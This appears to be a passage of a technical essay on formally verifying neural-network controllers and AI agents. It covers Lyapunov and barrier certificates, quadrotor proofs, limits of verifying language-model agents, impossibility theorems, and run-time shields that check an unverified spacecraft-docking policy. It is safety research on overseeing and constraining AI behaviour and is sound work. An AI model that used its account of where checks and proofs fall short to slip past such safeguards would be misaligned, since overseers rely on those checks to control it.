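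A certificate can also work when the analysis of the controller is imprecise. Suppose again that a tool can prove only that the command in the toy example is within 0.01 of −0.5*x*. Then *V* is guaranteed to fall only when *x* is more than 0.02 from zero, and the proof shows that *x* ends up within about 0.02 of the target. The reachable set settled at the same width, 0.04. Published proofs also often exclude a small area around the target.

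### Barriers and supermartingales

A Lyapunov function shows that a system arrives, but not that it avoids anything on the way. A *barrier function* *B* deals with avoidance. It needs a threshold δ such that:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ δ at every starting state
- *B*(*x*) > δ at every unsafe state
- if *B*(*x*) ≤ δ, then *B*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ δ

With a barrier, the system starts below the threshold, no step takes it across, and all unsafe states are above it. If the toy loop counts as unsafe when *x* is outside [−1, 1], *x*² works as a barrier with δ = 0.5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for systems that move continuously, using a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The rate of change of *h* must be at least −α*h* for some positive α, so the closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly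 it can approach it.

Many systems are partly random, and for those a proof can at best bound a probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, which proves that a system reaches a target and avoids unsafe states with probability at least *p*. It is a function *V* that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

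- *V*(*x*) ≤ 1 at every starting state
- *V*(*x*) ≥ 1/(1 − *p*) at every unsafe state
- outside the target, wherever *V*(*x*) ≤ 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* after one step is at most *V*(*x*) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0

For *p* = 0.99, *V* starts at 1 or less and is at least 100 at any unsafe state. Its average never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Because *V* can't be negative, its average also can't keep falling by ε forever, so in the remaining cases the system must reach the target. This is the kind of quantitative guarantee that guaranteed-safe AI requires, and it has no time limit.

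### Training a controller with its certificate

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, alternated between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions on a sample of states. The verifier is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. It either proves that the conditions hold over the whole domain or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its sample.

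Calling a solver in every round is expensive. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and the certificate together, and save the expensive verifier for the end:

1. Start with a controller and a candidate *V* that already roughly work, and a small box of states around the target.
2. Pick many states in the box and use gradients to move them towards the worst violations of the conditions.
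3. Add the violations to the training set, and adjust the controller and *V* to reduce them. Part of the training objective also rewards a larger certified region.
4. Repeat, enlarging the box, until the search finds no more violations.
5. Run the verifier over the whole box.

The first four steps don't prove that the conditions hold, because a gradient search can miss violations. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, provides the proof by computing a linear bound on each condition over the whole box. If a bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box in two and checks each half. It can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

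A candidate certificate can come from any source. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

A controller with no visible violations may still be slow to verify, because the verifier computes bounds over boxes of states rather than checking single states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the bounds themselves in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. During training, their method splits the boxes that are hardest to prove, and the verifier later reuses those splits. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that, on a simplified quadrotor, a controller trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

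### The 2024 quadrotor proofs

The largest systems Yang and colleagues verified are two versions of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In the first, the controller knows the full state, which consists of two position coordinates, the tilt, and their rates of change. The controller has two layers of eight neurons, and *V* is a quadratic function with learned coefficients. The box extends 0.75 metres from the hover point in each direction and includes tilts up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 metres per second along each axis. The certified region is the part of this box where *V* is below ρ. Verification took 1.1 hours.

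In the second version, the quadrotor has to hold a constant height, and its only sensor is a lidar that measures distance along six rays. A second network, also with two layers of eight neurons, estimates the state from those readings. The proof covers eight variables, four for the true state and four for the estimation errors, and it took 8.9 hours even though the box was much narrower. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that can't observe its full state.

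Yang and colleagues' definition of the region was crucial. They require each state in the box to pass one of two tests. Either *V* is at least ρ, which puts the state outside the certified region, or *V* falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box. Earlier methods required *V* to fall throughout the box, and on both quadrotors the gradient search could always find a state that violated this requirement.

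The competition's 12-variable quadrotor is a much bigger problem, but its proof covers only five seconds and fixes the starting values of half the variables, whereas the certificates cover all future time and let every variable vary.

### Larger systems in 2025 and 2026

Progress before 2024 was slow. Yang and colleagues report that a leading method from 2019 struggled beyond two state variables and that one from 2023 reached four. Three groups have gone further since then. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked for much larger regions of attraction in continuous time in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) used a different type of certificate in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) restricted themselves to systems with a special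 structure in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*.

| Source | System | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Converges to hover |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Converges to constant height |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Cart-pole | 4 | Converges to upright |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Never leaves one region |
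| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Full quadrotor | 12 | No proof |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Trajectories converge on each other within a region |
| Alavi and colleagues | Traffic network | 1,000 | Avoids unsafe states |
| Alavi and colleagues | Oscillator network | 13,659 | Avoids unsafe states |

The 2025 results of Li and colleagues show how much the tools have improved and their remaining limits. On one two-variable system, α,β-CROWN took four seconds, while dReal, a widely used SMT solver, took almost 11 hours. The cart-pole took 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, they spent 58 hours verifying only a very thin shell around one region, which is enough to prove that the system never leaves that region.

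For the 12-variable quadrotor, all of the more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but a long enough gradient search could often find states that violated the certificate's conditions. The controller may well work, but this *V* doesn't prove it. Sampling can't prove it either, because a grid of a million points in 12 dimensions has only about three points along each axis.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and verified a controller for their ten-variable quadrotor in under ten minutes. Their certificate shows that the system is *contracting*, which means that any two trajectories get steadily closer by a suitable measure of distance. But this holds only while the trajectories stay in the region the certificate covers, and the certificate doesn't prove that they stay there. The method also checks 2ⁿ cases for *n* variables, which is 1,024 cases for ten variables, about a million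 for 20 and more than 10¹⁵ for 50.

Certificates for random systems are less advanced. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for random processes with three to five dimensions, for which an earlier method found none.

The networks with thousands of variables can be verified because they are *monotone*. In a monotone traffic model, if one state has at least as many cars on every road as another, it will still have at least as many at the next step. Alavi and colleagues also require that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. The worst state in any cell is then its top corner, so checking corners covers the whole cell. Under some assumptions about how the cells divide the state space, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

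In these results the neural network is the certificate, and the method works for a system with a neural controller only if the controller preserves the ordering. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though a proof about the larger system may be too loose to be useful. Ammann's power grid could be a favourable case, because some power systems can be made monotone through droop control, which adjusts the generators' output as the grid's frequency drifts. A designer would then have to restrict the neural controller to keep the system monotone.

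### What the check costs and assumes

A conventional formal proof takes little computation to check because every step is written down, but a learned *V* comes without such steps. To establish that its inequalities hold across a region, the verifier has to solve an NP-complete kind of network verification problem, with the controller, the plant and the certificate combined into one function. With the certificate, the verifier doesn't have to repeat this for every time step, but it does have to cover the whole region, including states the system would rarely visit.

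The computation required therefore depends heavily on dimension, as it does when reachability tools split a starting set. α,β-CROWN splits only where necessary, but Yang and colleagues still name dimension as a challenge. Ammann's claim that checking is far easier than finding fits the two-variable systems, which take seconds, much better than the six-variable ones.

Loose bounds are a problem here too. Harapanahalli and colleagues wrote the same contraction condition in two algebraically equivalent ways and bounded both expressions over the same ranges. The condition holds if the expression is never positive. The upper bound was 1.5 for one version, which is inconclusive, and exactly 0 for the other, which proves the condition.

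Most of these proofs also need the plant's equations. The lidar proof assumes that the only uncertainty is in the initial state and its estimate, so it leaves out sensor noise and gusts. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for wind on a planar quadrotor, but only enough to cause a sideways acceleration of 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03% of gravity. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor replaces the quadrotor's equations. This makes the check easier, but the resulting theorem applies only to the network's approximation of the quadrotor.

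Data-driven methods don't require equations for the plant, but they still require assumptions about it. Alavi and colleagues need a correct simulator and prior knowledge that the system is monotone. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a controller trained on measurements of a levitated iron ball. The ball has three state variables, and it is hard to see how measurements could support a similar proof for an open-ended environment.

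A certificate also depends on the checking software being correct. Yang and colleagues found a bug in a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues, who had reported a certificate for a six-variable aircraft. The verifier was supposed to skip only a tiny cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in magnitude. Instead, it skipped every state in which any one of them was below 0.1, which is nearly half of the region being verified. With the bug fixed, the method could no longer train a certified controller for the aircraft. Li and colleagues found that two other published methods mishandled the target state, which made their convergence guarantees unsound.

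A certificate proves only the property that somebody encoded. The quadrotor's Lyapunov function shows that it ends up hovering at the right point, but it could hit a bystander on the way and still satisfy every inequality. Ruling out that collision requires a barrier function and a model that includes the bystander. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and wants tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

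### Combining certificates

If verification takes too much computation in high dimensions, an obvious remedy is to verify a large system in parts. A hundred six-variable checks are far easier than one 600-variable check, but the parts affect each other, which complicates this approach.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* handles this by giving each part an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose two toy loops are coupled:

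next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.1*y*, next *y* = 0.5*y* + 0.1*x*

If both variables start between −1 and 1, the proof for the first loop can assume that *y* is in that range and guarantee that *x* stays within 0.6 of zero at the next step. The same argument works for the second loop with *x* and *y* swapped. The reasoning is sound rather than circular because each guarantee relies only on the step before.

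The ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general version of the rule. The whole system inherits a certificate if the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. The paper extends this to Lyapunov functions for parts that receive outside inputs. It develops the algebra and leaves practical tools to future work.

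Somebody also has to find suitable assumptions and guarantees, and sometimes none exist. Change the coupling to:

next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.6*y*, next *y* = 0.5*y* − 0.6*x*

This pair is stable because *x*² + *y*² falls by 39% at every step, but separate limits on the two variables can't prove it. If *x* must stay within *a* of zero and *y* within *b*, the first loop needs 0.6*b* ≤ 0.5*a* and the second needs 0.6*a* ≤ 0.5*b*, and these can't both be true. Separate limits ignore the dependence between the variables, just as bounding *u* separately from *x* did in the original toy loop. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) call designing such contracts much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular.

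Designers can also combine certificates in sequence. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that splits a long task into shorter ones and learns a policy and a reach-avoid supermartingale for each. The failure probabilities add up, so each subtask needs a stronger guarantee than the whole task. For example, ten subtasks that each succeed with probability 99% guarantee only about 90% for the whole task.

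Composition is most promising for systems made of weakly connected parts, such as power grids or fleets of vehicles. It helps much less with a single large neural network, which isn't divided into components with their own specifications.

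## A language-model agent as the thing to be verified

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer with software tools such as a browser or an email account, and adds the result to the text that the model reads. It is a closed loop like the cruise controller, because each action changes what the model sees next. A proof of the same kind would need the same ingredients: a state, dynamics, a starting set, a horizon, a specification and a network. The horizon and the network are much bigger for an agent, and nobody knows how to write down the state, dynamics, starting set or specification in full.

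### Filling in the parts

Take an agent that answers a company's email. It can read the inbox, open files, search the web and send messages.

A language-model agent has a long horizon. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes one pass through the network. A 500-token reply needs as many passes as the whole cart-pole proof covers, and an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task needs 200 times as many. The software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities from the network, so most proofs about an agent would have to bound a probability.

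The network is also far larger than any verified controller. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, has about two billion parameters. The quadrotor controller in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is part of a benchmark network with 275 parameters, so Gemma 2 2B has about seven million times as many.

Language models also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU neurons. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network scores the other tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Each score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input, so straight-line bounds on it are loose. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction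 Refinement* (2026) develops tighter bounds for these products to reduce false alarms.

Attention weights raise the same problem of lost dependence as the toy loop. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens. Suppose a tool has shown that the first weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The weights must sum to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention. A tool that keeps only the separate ranges can't prove this, because they allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

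Better tools could help with all of that, but they wouldn't supply the missing parts. The agent's state includes the text it has read and written, which the software records exactly. It also includes the mailbox, the files, the websites it visits and the people who read its messages. Programmers could in principle describe the mailbox and the files, since those are software too. But nobody has a list of the relevant facts about the people, let alone equations for how they respond.

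Choosing the starting set is difficult even without modeling the world outside the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. A verifier could try to cover all of them, but they include every message designed to mislead the agent, so the property would probably not hold for the whole set. A narrower set, such as all honest requests for a refund, has no mathematical definition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that there is still no adequate mathematical model of tokens and of changes that preserve meaning.

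Researchers usually get around this with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent tokens. They draw a small box around a sentence's embeddings and try to prove that a property holds at every point in it. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, and a good paraphrase may be far outside it.

| Part | Cruise controller | Email agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
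| State | Six numbers | Text so far, mailbox, files, websites, people | A list of the relevant facts about the outside world |
| Dynamics | A few equations | Exact for the text, possible for the tools | Equations for people and the open web |
| Starting set | A small box | Every inbox and request it might face | A definition of requests with the same meaning |
| Horizon | 50 passes | Perhaps 100,000 passes | Nothing, but it is much longer |
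| Specification | One inequality | Exact rules about data, or "do no harm" | A formula for harm |
| Network | About 1,800 weights | Billions of weights | Nothing, but it is much larger |

A verifier that could handle any network instantly would remove the difficulties in the fourth and last rows, but the user would still have no way to state the theorem that the agent does no harm. The lack of a theorem to prove is a better objection to verifying an agent end to end than the size of the network.

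### Formal results on transformers

Researchers have proved properties of transformers by keeping one part of this problem and dropping the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) covers every possible input but shrinks everything else. Its network has one layer and 8,320 parameters, and should output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

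The network has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives an accuracy of 99.92%, averaged over 151 separately trained copies of the network, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used *mechanistic interpretability*, working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. This network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, so most of its attention goes to the largest, and it copies whatever it attends to. A proof that uses part of this explanation needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, where brute force takes four million times as many, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

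Proofs that rely more on the explanation are about 16 times shorter again, but the best of them guarantees only 70%. The explanation leaves out small, patternless parts of the weights, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call this compounding noise a key challenge, and it would presumably get worse in a network with dozens of layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

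Zhang and colleagues instead tested a narrower property of a real language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They asked whether an attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel, keeps attending most to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. They tested two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had classified as detectors of repeated words. When each embedding coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence.

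That is a real difference between two heads that looked alike, but the changes are tiny. Even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover swapping a single word. Past the first layer, the published results also rely on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues calculated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed to break 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

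In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the difference between a layer of a language model and an *interpretable replacement network*, a simpler stand-in whose active features people can label and read. They worked one layer at a time, on models up to the size of Gemma 2 2B. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so for each layer they built a set around the values that particular paraphrases produce there. They did not prove that the values from other paraphrases fall inside it.

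They also found that GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym. It is therefore false that synonyms never change GPT-2's prediction, and no verifier, however fast, could prove that they don't. A larger model may change its prediction less often, but some attempts to verify a language model will fail because the model lacks the property to be proved.

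VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for verifying networks without a plant, includes two vision transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The task is to prove that an image's label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255.

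The same competition has a language benchmark in which two small networks, each with about 4,000 parameters, classify sentences. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof starts from 30 such numbers, so it does not cover the language model. The benchmark's designers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind to screen what reaches a larger model.

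The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. But almost a third of those problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, so the total is a poor guide to how well the tools do on large networks.

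The verdicts also depend on the tools being correct. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Statistical methods avoid the size problem. Two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, offer *conformal prediction*, which uses sampled runs to compute a bound that a new run will fall within with a stated probability. A simpler method is to test a system on *n* independent random inputs. If it never fails, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This works for an agent of any size because it doesn't require examining the weights.

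Showing a failure rate below one in a million this way takes three million runs without a failure. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and someone attacking an email agent will choose messages deliberately.

| Result | Parameters | Property | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,320 | Average accuracy over all inputs | Proof |
| Zhang and colleagues | 124 million | A head's main target survives changes smaller than a word | Proof in the first layer, partly sampled after that |
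| Ladner and Althoff | Up to 2 billion, one layer at a time | A stand-in stays close to the layer | Proof for a set built from chosen paraphrases |
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000–76,000 | A label survives slight pixel changes | Proof if a tool succeeds |
| Sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP | 4,000 | One label throughout a box of embeddings | Proof if a tool succeeds |
| VGG16 in VNN-COMP | 138 million | A label survives changes to one or more pixels | Proof if a tool succeeds |
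| Random testing | Any number | Failure rate on one distribution of inputs | Statistical bound |

None of these results covers a language model choosing actions over many steps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that there are no provable guarantees yet for alignment techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. But it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible, though the work on GPT-2 suggests that the first properties to be proved will be very narrow.

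### Does difficulty grow with size?

The sceptic's premise is that verification gets harder as networks grow. VNN-COMP 2026 offers a cleaner test of this than the small controllers did. Konstantin Kaulen, one of its organisers, trained standard and wider versions of the same image classifier and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted pixel change | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wider network |
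|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

With the method and the kind of property held fixed, the wider network was clearly harder to verify in two cases out of three. In the third case, Kaulen had trained both networks to withstand much larger changes, and the extra width made no difference. That training reduced their accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to about 57%, compared with about 84% for the two networks trained for smaller changes.

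So the premise mostly holds when the properties being verified are similar, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of property. VGG16 is about 500,000 times as large as the quadrotor benchmark's network, yet a problem that changes one pixel lets only a few input values vary, while the quadrotor proof has to cover a whole region of six-dimensional space.

This helps both the sceptic and the optimist less than it first appears to. Researchers can prove a theorem about a large model by asking a narrower question, accepting a probabilistic guarantee, or training the model to be easier to verify. But a narrow theorem about attention wouldn't rule out the email agent sending the wrong file, and a statistical bound wouldn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Training for verification is more promising, but a loss of accuracy like the one in Kaulen's networks would make most agents useless.

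### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some critics argue that the problem is unsolvable in principle. They usually start from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever do something unsafe. Suppose one could. Take any program *M*, and write a new one that runs *M* and then does something unsafe. If running *M* is harmless, the new program is unsafe exactly when *M* stops. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

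Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and a checker that must give the right answer about all of them. A fixed network with a limited input is a finite object, and Gross and colleagues determined their network's accuracy by trying every input. Doing the same for a language model is possible in principle but would take far too much computation in practice. Like the worst-case results about neural networks, Rice's theorem also does not rule out checkers that sometimes answer "undecided" or programs designed to be verified.

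Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, aim at AI directly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, but their theorem depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
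- A system is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, the system *A* has to decide whether programs always stop. A program *G* runs *A* on *G* itself. If *A* outputs that *G* always stops, *G* runs forever. Otherwise, *G* stops at once. If *A* is safe, it can't output that *G* always stops, because *G* would then run forever and the output would be false. So *G* stops, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines, but *A* can never output that answer.

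The argument is valid, but the loss is small. *A* remains perfectly safe and only fails to answer a question built around its own answer. A second AI system built on the assumption that *A* is safe could give the human's proof, though there would be a similar question that it could not answer. "Safe" here also concerns true statements rather than harmful actions. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which their result does not rule out, could still be useful in practice.

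*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a much broader conclusion, that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can run any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction. It requires a verifier that is never wrong, always answers and works in reasonable time.

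Such a verifier is still impossible if the system is limited to finite hardware. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures, so none can certify safety across every possible hardware configuration. The paper also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the system next rewrites itself.

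Gumbau Mezquita grants, however, that checking one specific finite system is decidable, although it may take far too long. According to the paper, the result about rewrites also does not apply to some designs, such as a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, or one that halts after each change until a verifier has approved the new version. Gumbau Mezquita counts these restrictions as sacrifices of generality or speed, but for somebody who wants a safe system, they look more like ordinary design requirements.

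The paper is also wrong to claim, as one step in its argument, that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so a system can always misbehave somewhere else. That is true of testing, but a proof works from the program's definition. The certificate for the toy loop uses one line of algebra to cover infinitely many states and all future time.

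The paper's argument against supervision has a similar gap. The argument is that only an AGI could audit an AGI, so each auditor would need another AGI to audit it, without end. A small proof checker can end this regress for any claim that comes with a proof. Finding that proof may still be infeasible, and the theorems are a good reason not to expect one tool to certify any AI system a developer might build.

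### Replacing the network with code

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that if nobody can prove a large network is safe, critical jobs should go to ordinary code that people can verify. A network might still learn how to do the job. Researchers would then extract the algorithm it had learned, rewrite it as code and prove the code correct.

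This proposal uses the evidence from small controllers as a reason to change the design. It also removes the need to prove that the code matches the network, since the code only has to satisfy the specification. Gross and colleagues could guarantee only about 70% accuracy from the fuller versions of their explanation, because the proof had to account for every stray weight. Someone who just wants the largest of four numbers can write the same idea in one line of code and prove it correct for every input.

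That works only if there is a specification. For a task like reading a customer's email, the best available definition of a good answer may be the network's own output, in which case the code has to match the network closely.

One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 tests such a match for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Researchers at Stony Brook University approximated a network of 203,000 parameters with a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. The tools try to prove that the network stays within a stated margin of the formulas. This goes well beyond picking the largest of four numbers, but the network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. With more inputs, covering the input space with regions would quickly become impractical.

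For language models, the nearest equivalents are the replacement networks that Ladner and Althoff studied, which are neural networks rather than code. Training these networks for verification cut the proven gap between GPT-2 and its replacement at one layer by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 across its paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself being fragile. If a model's internal features change that much with the wording, it is hard to see what algorithm anyone could extract from it.

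Extraction may be unnecessary for many jobs, because language models can now write substantial programs directly. The runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026 was Vibecheck, a verification tool that two researchers at Stony Brook built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Vibecheck shows that AI can write such code, but nobody has proved the tool correct, and whether AI could do so is still an open question.

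In the email agent, code could control which addresses may receive which files, since a programmer can state that rule exactly. The network would still have to work out what a customer is asking for.

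## Shielding an unverified policy: spacecraft docking

A shield checks each command the network issues, so the network itself can remain unverified. Aerospace engineers, who call this technique *run-time assurance*, have built several shields for the docking task that the competition's tools left unresolved. A few lines of algebra prove that, with a shield, the spacecraft will stay within its speed limit indefinitely, whichever network controls it. The proof relies on conditions that docking meets unusually well, most importantly that a safe action is always available.

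### The docking task

A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches a target that circles Earth every 102 minutes. Four numbers describe its state relative to the target: a position of *x* metres away from Earth and *y* metres along the orbit, and velocities *p* and *q* in those two directions. Sasaki and colleagues give the equations of motion:

rate of change of *x* = *p*

rate of change of *y* = *q*

rate of change of *p* = 3*n*²*x* + 2*nq* + *F*/12

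rate of change of *q* = −2*np* + *G*/12

*F* and *G* are the thrusts in newtons, and *n* = 0.001027 radians per second is the target's angular speed around its orbit. The terms with *n* describe how two objects on slightly different orbits drift apart or together. They contribute less than 0.001 metres per second squared of acceleration anywhere in the competition's starting set, whereas one newton of thrust contributes 0.083. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, sets both thrusts once a second.

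The specification is a speed limit:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2*n* × distance

The craft may touch the target at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the speed limit rises by about 2 millimetres per second for every metre of distance. A craft starting at *x* = 70 and *y* = 70 is 99 metres from the target, so its limit is 0.403 metres per second. Its starting velocity can be up to 0.28 metres per second along each axis, which gives a maximum speed of 0.396 metres per second, only 7 millimetres per second below the limit.

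### One second with a shield

Suppose that the craft starts there at its fastest, heading straight for the target, and the network commands full thrust in the same direction. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, allow up to one newton along each axis. A shield handles the command in three steps:

1. Predict the craft's state one second later.
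2. Test whether the craft could still stay within the rule from there on.
3. If so, pass the command. If not, substitute the nearest command that passes the test.

Full thrust would bring the speed to 0.514 metres per second, but the limit at the slightly shorter distance would be 0.4025, so the command fails the shield's check. The nearest safe command still pushes the craft towards the target, but with 0.057 newtons along each axis instead of 1, and leaves it exactly at the speed limit. If the network keeps commanding full thrust, the shield has to brake with just under 0.01 newtons so that the craft slows as fast as the limit falls.

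A policy this crude would dock in just under six minutes, arriving at 0.2 metres per second. A policy that always thrust away from the target would also obey the limit but would never dock. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) likewise warns that, in a related task where a filter keeps the craft out of a sphere around the target, a bad enough policy can still miss the dock.

### Invariant sets

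Step 2 checks beyond the next state because a system can obey a rule now and still be certain to break it later. Suppose the only rule is that the craft must not hit the target. A craft one metre away and closing at one metre per second obeys this rule, but it needs 6 metres to stop, even with full braking along its path at 0.083 metres per second squared.

The shield therefore needs a set of states from which the spacecraft can always stay safe. A set is *invariant* under a controller if the system never leaves it once inside. It is *control invariant* if, from every state in the set, some available command keeps the system in it. For the no-collision rule and motion along a straight line, the largest such set contains the states where speed² ≤ 2 × 0.083 × distance, the braking-distance formula.

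The worst case for the docking speed limit is a craft exactly at the limit and heading straight for the target. At speed *v*, its limit falls by 2*nv* each second. At distance *r*, the orbital terms can add at most 3*n*²*r* + 2*nv* to its speed each second. Braking at 3*n*²*r* + 4*nv* is therefore always enough to stay within the limit. Within 150 metres of the target, the braking required is at most 0.0026 metres per second squared, about a thirtieth of what the thrusters can deliver. So every state in that range that obeys the limit has a safe continuation, and the shield only has to check one second ahead.

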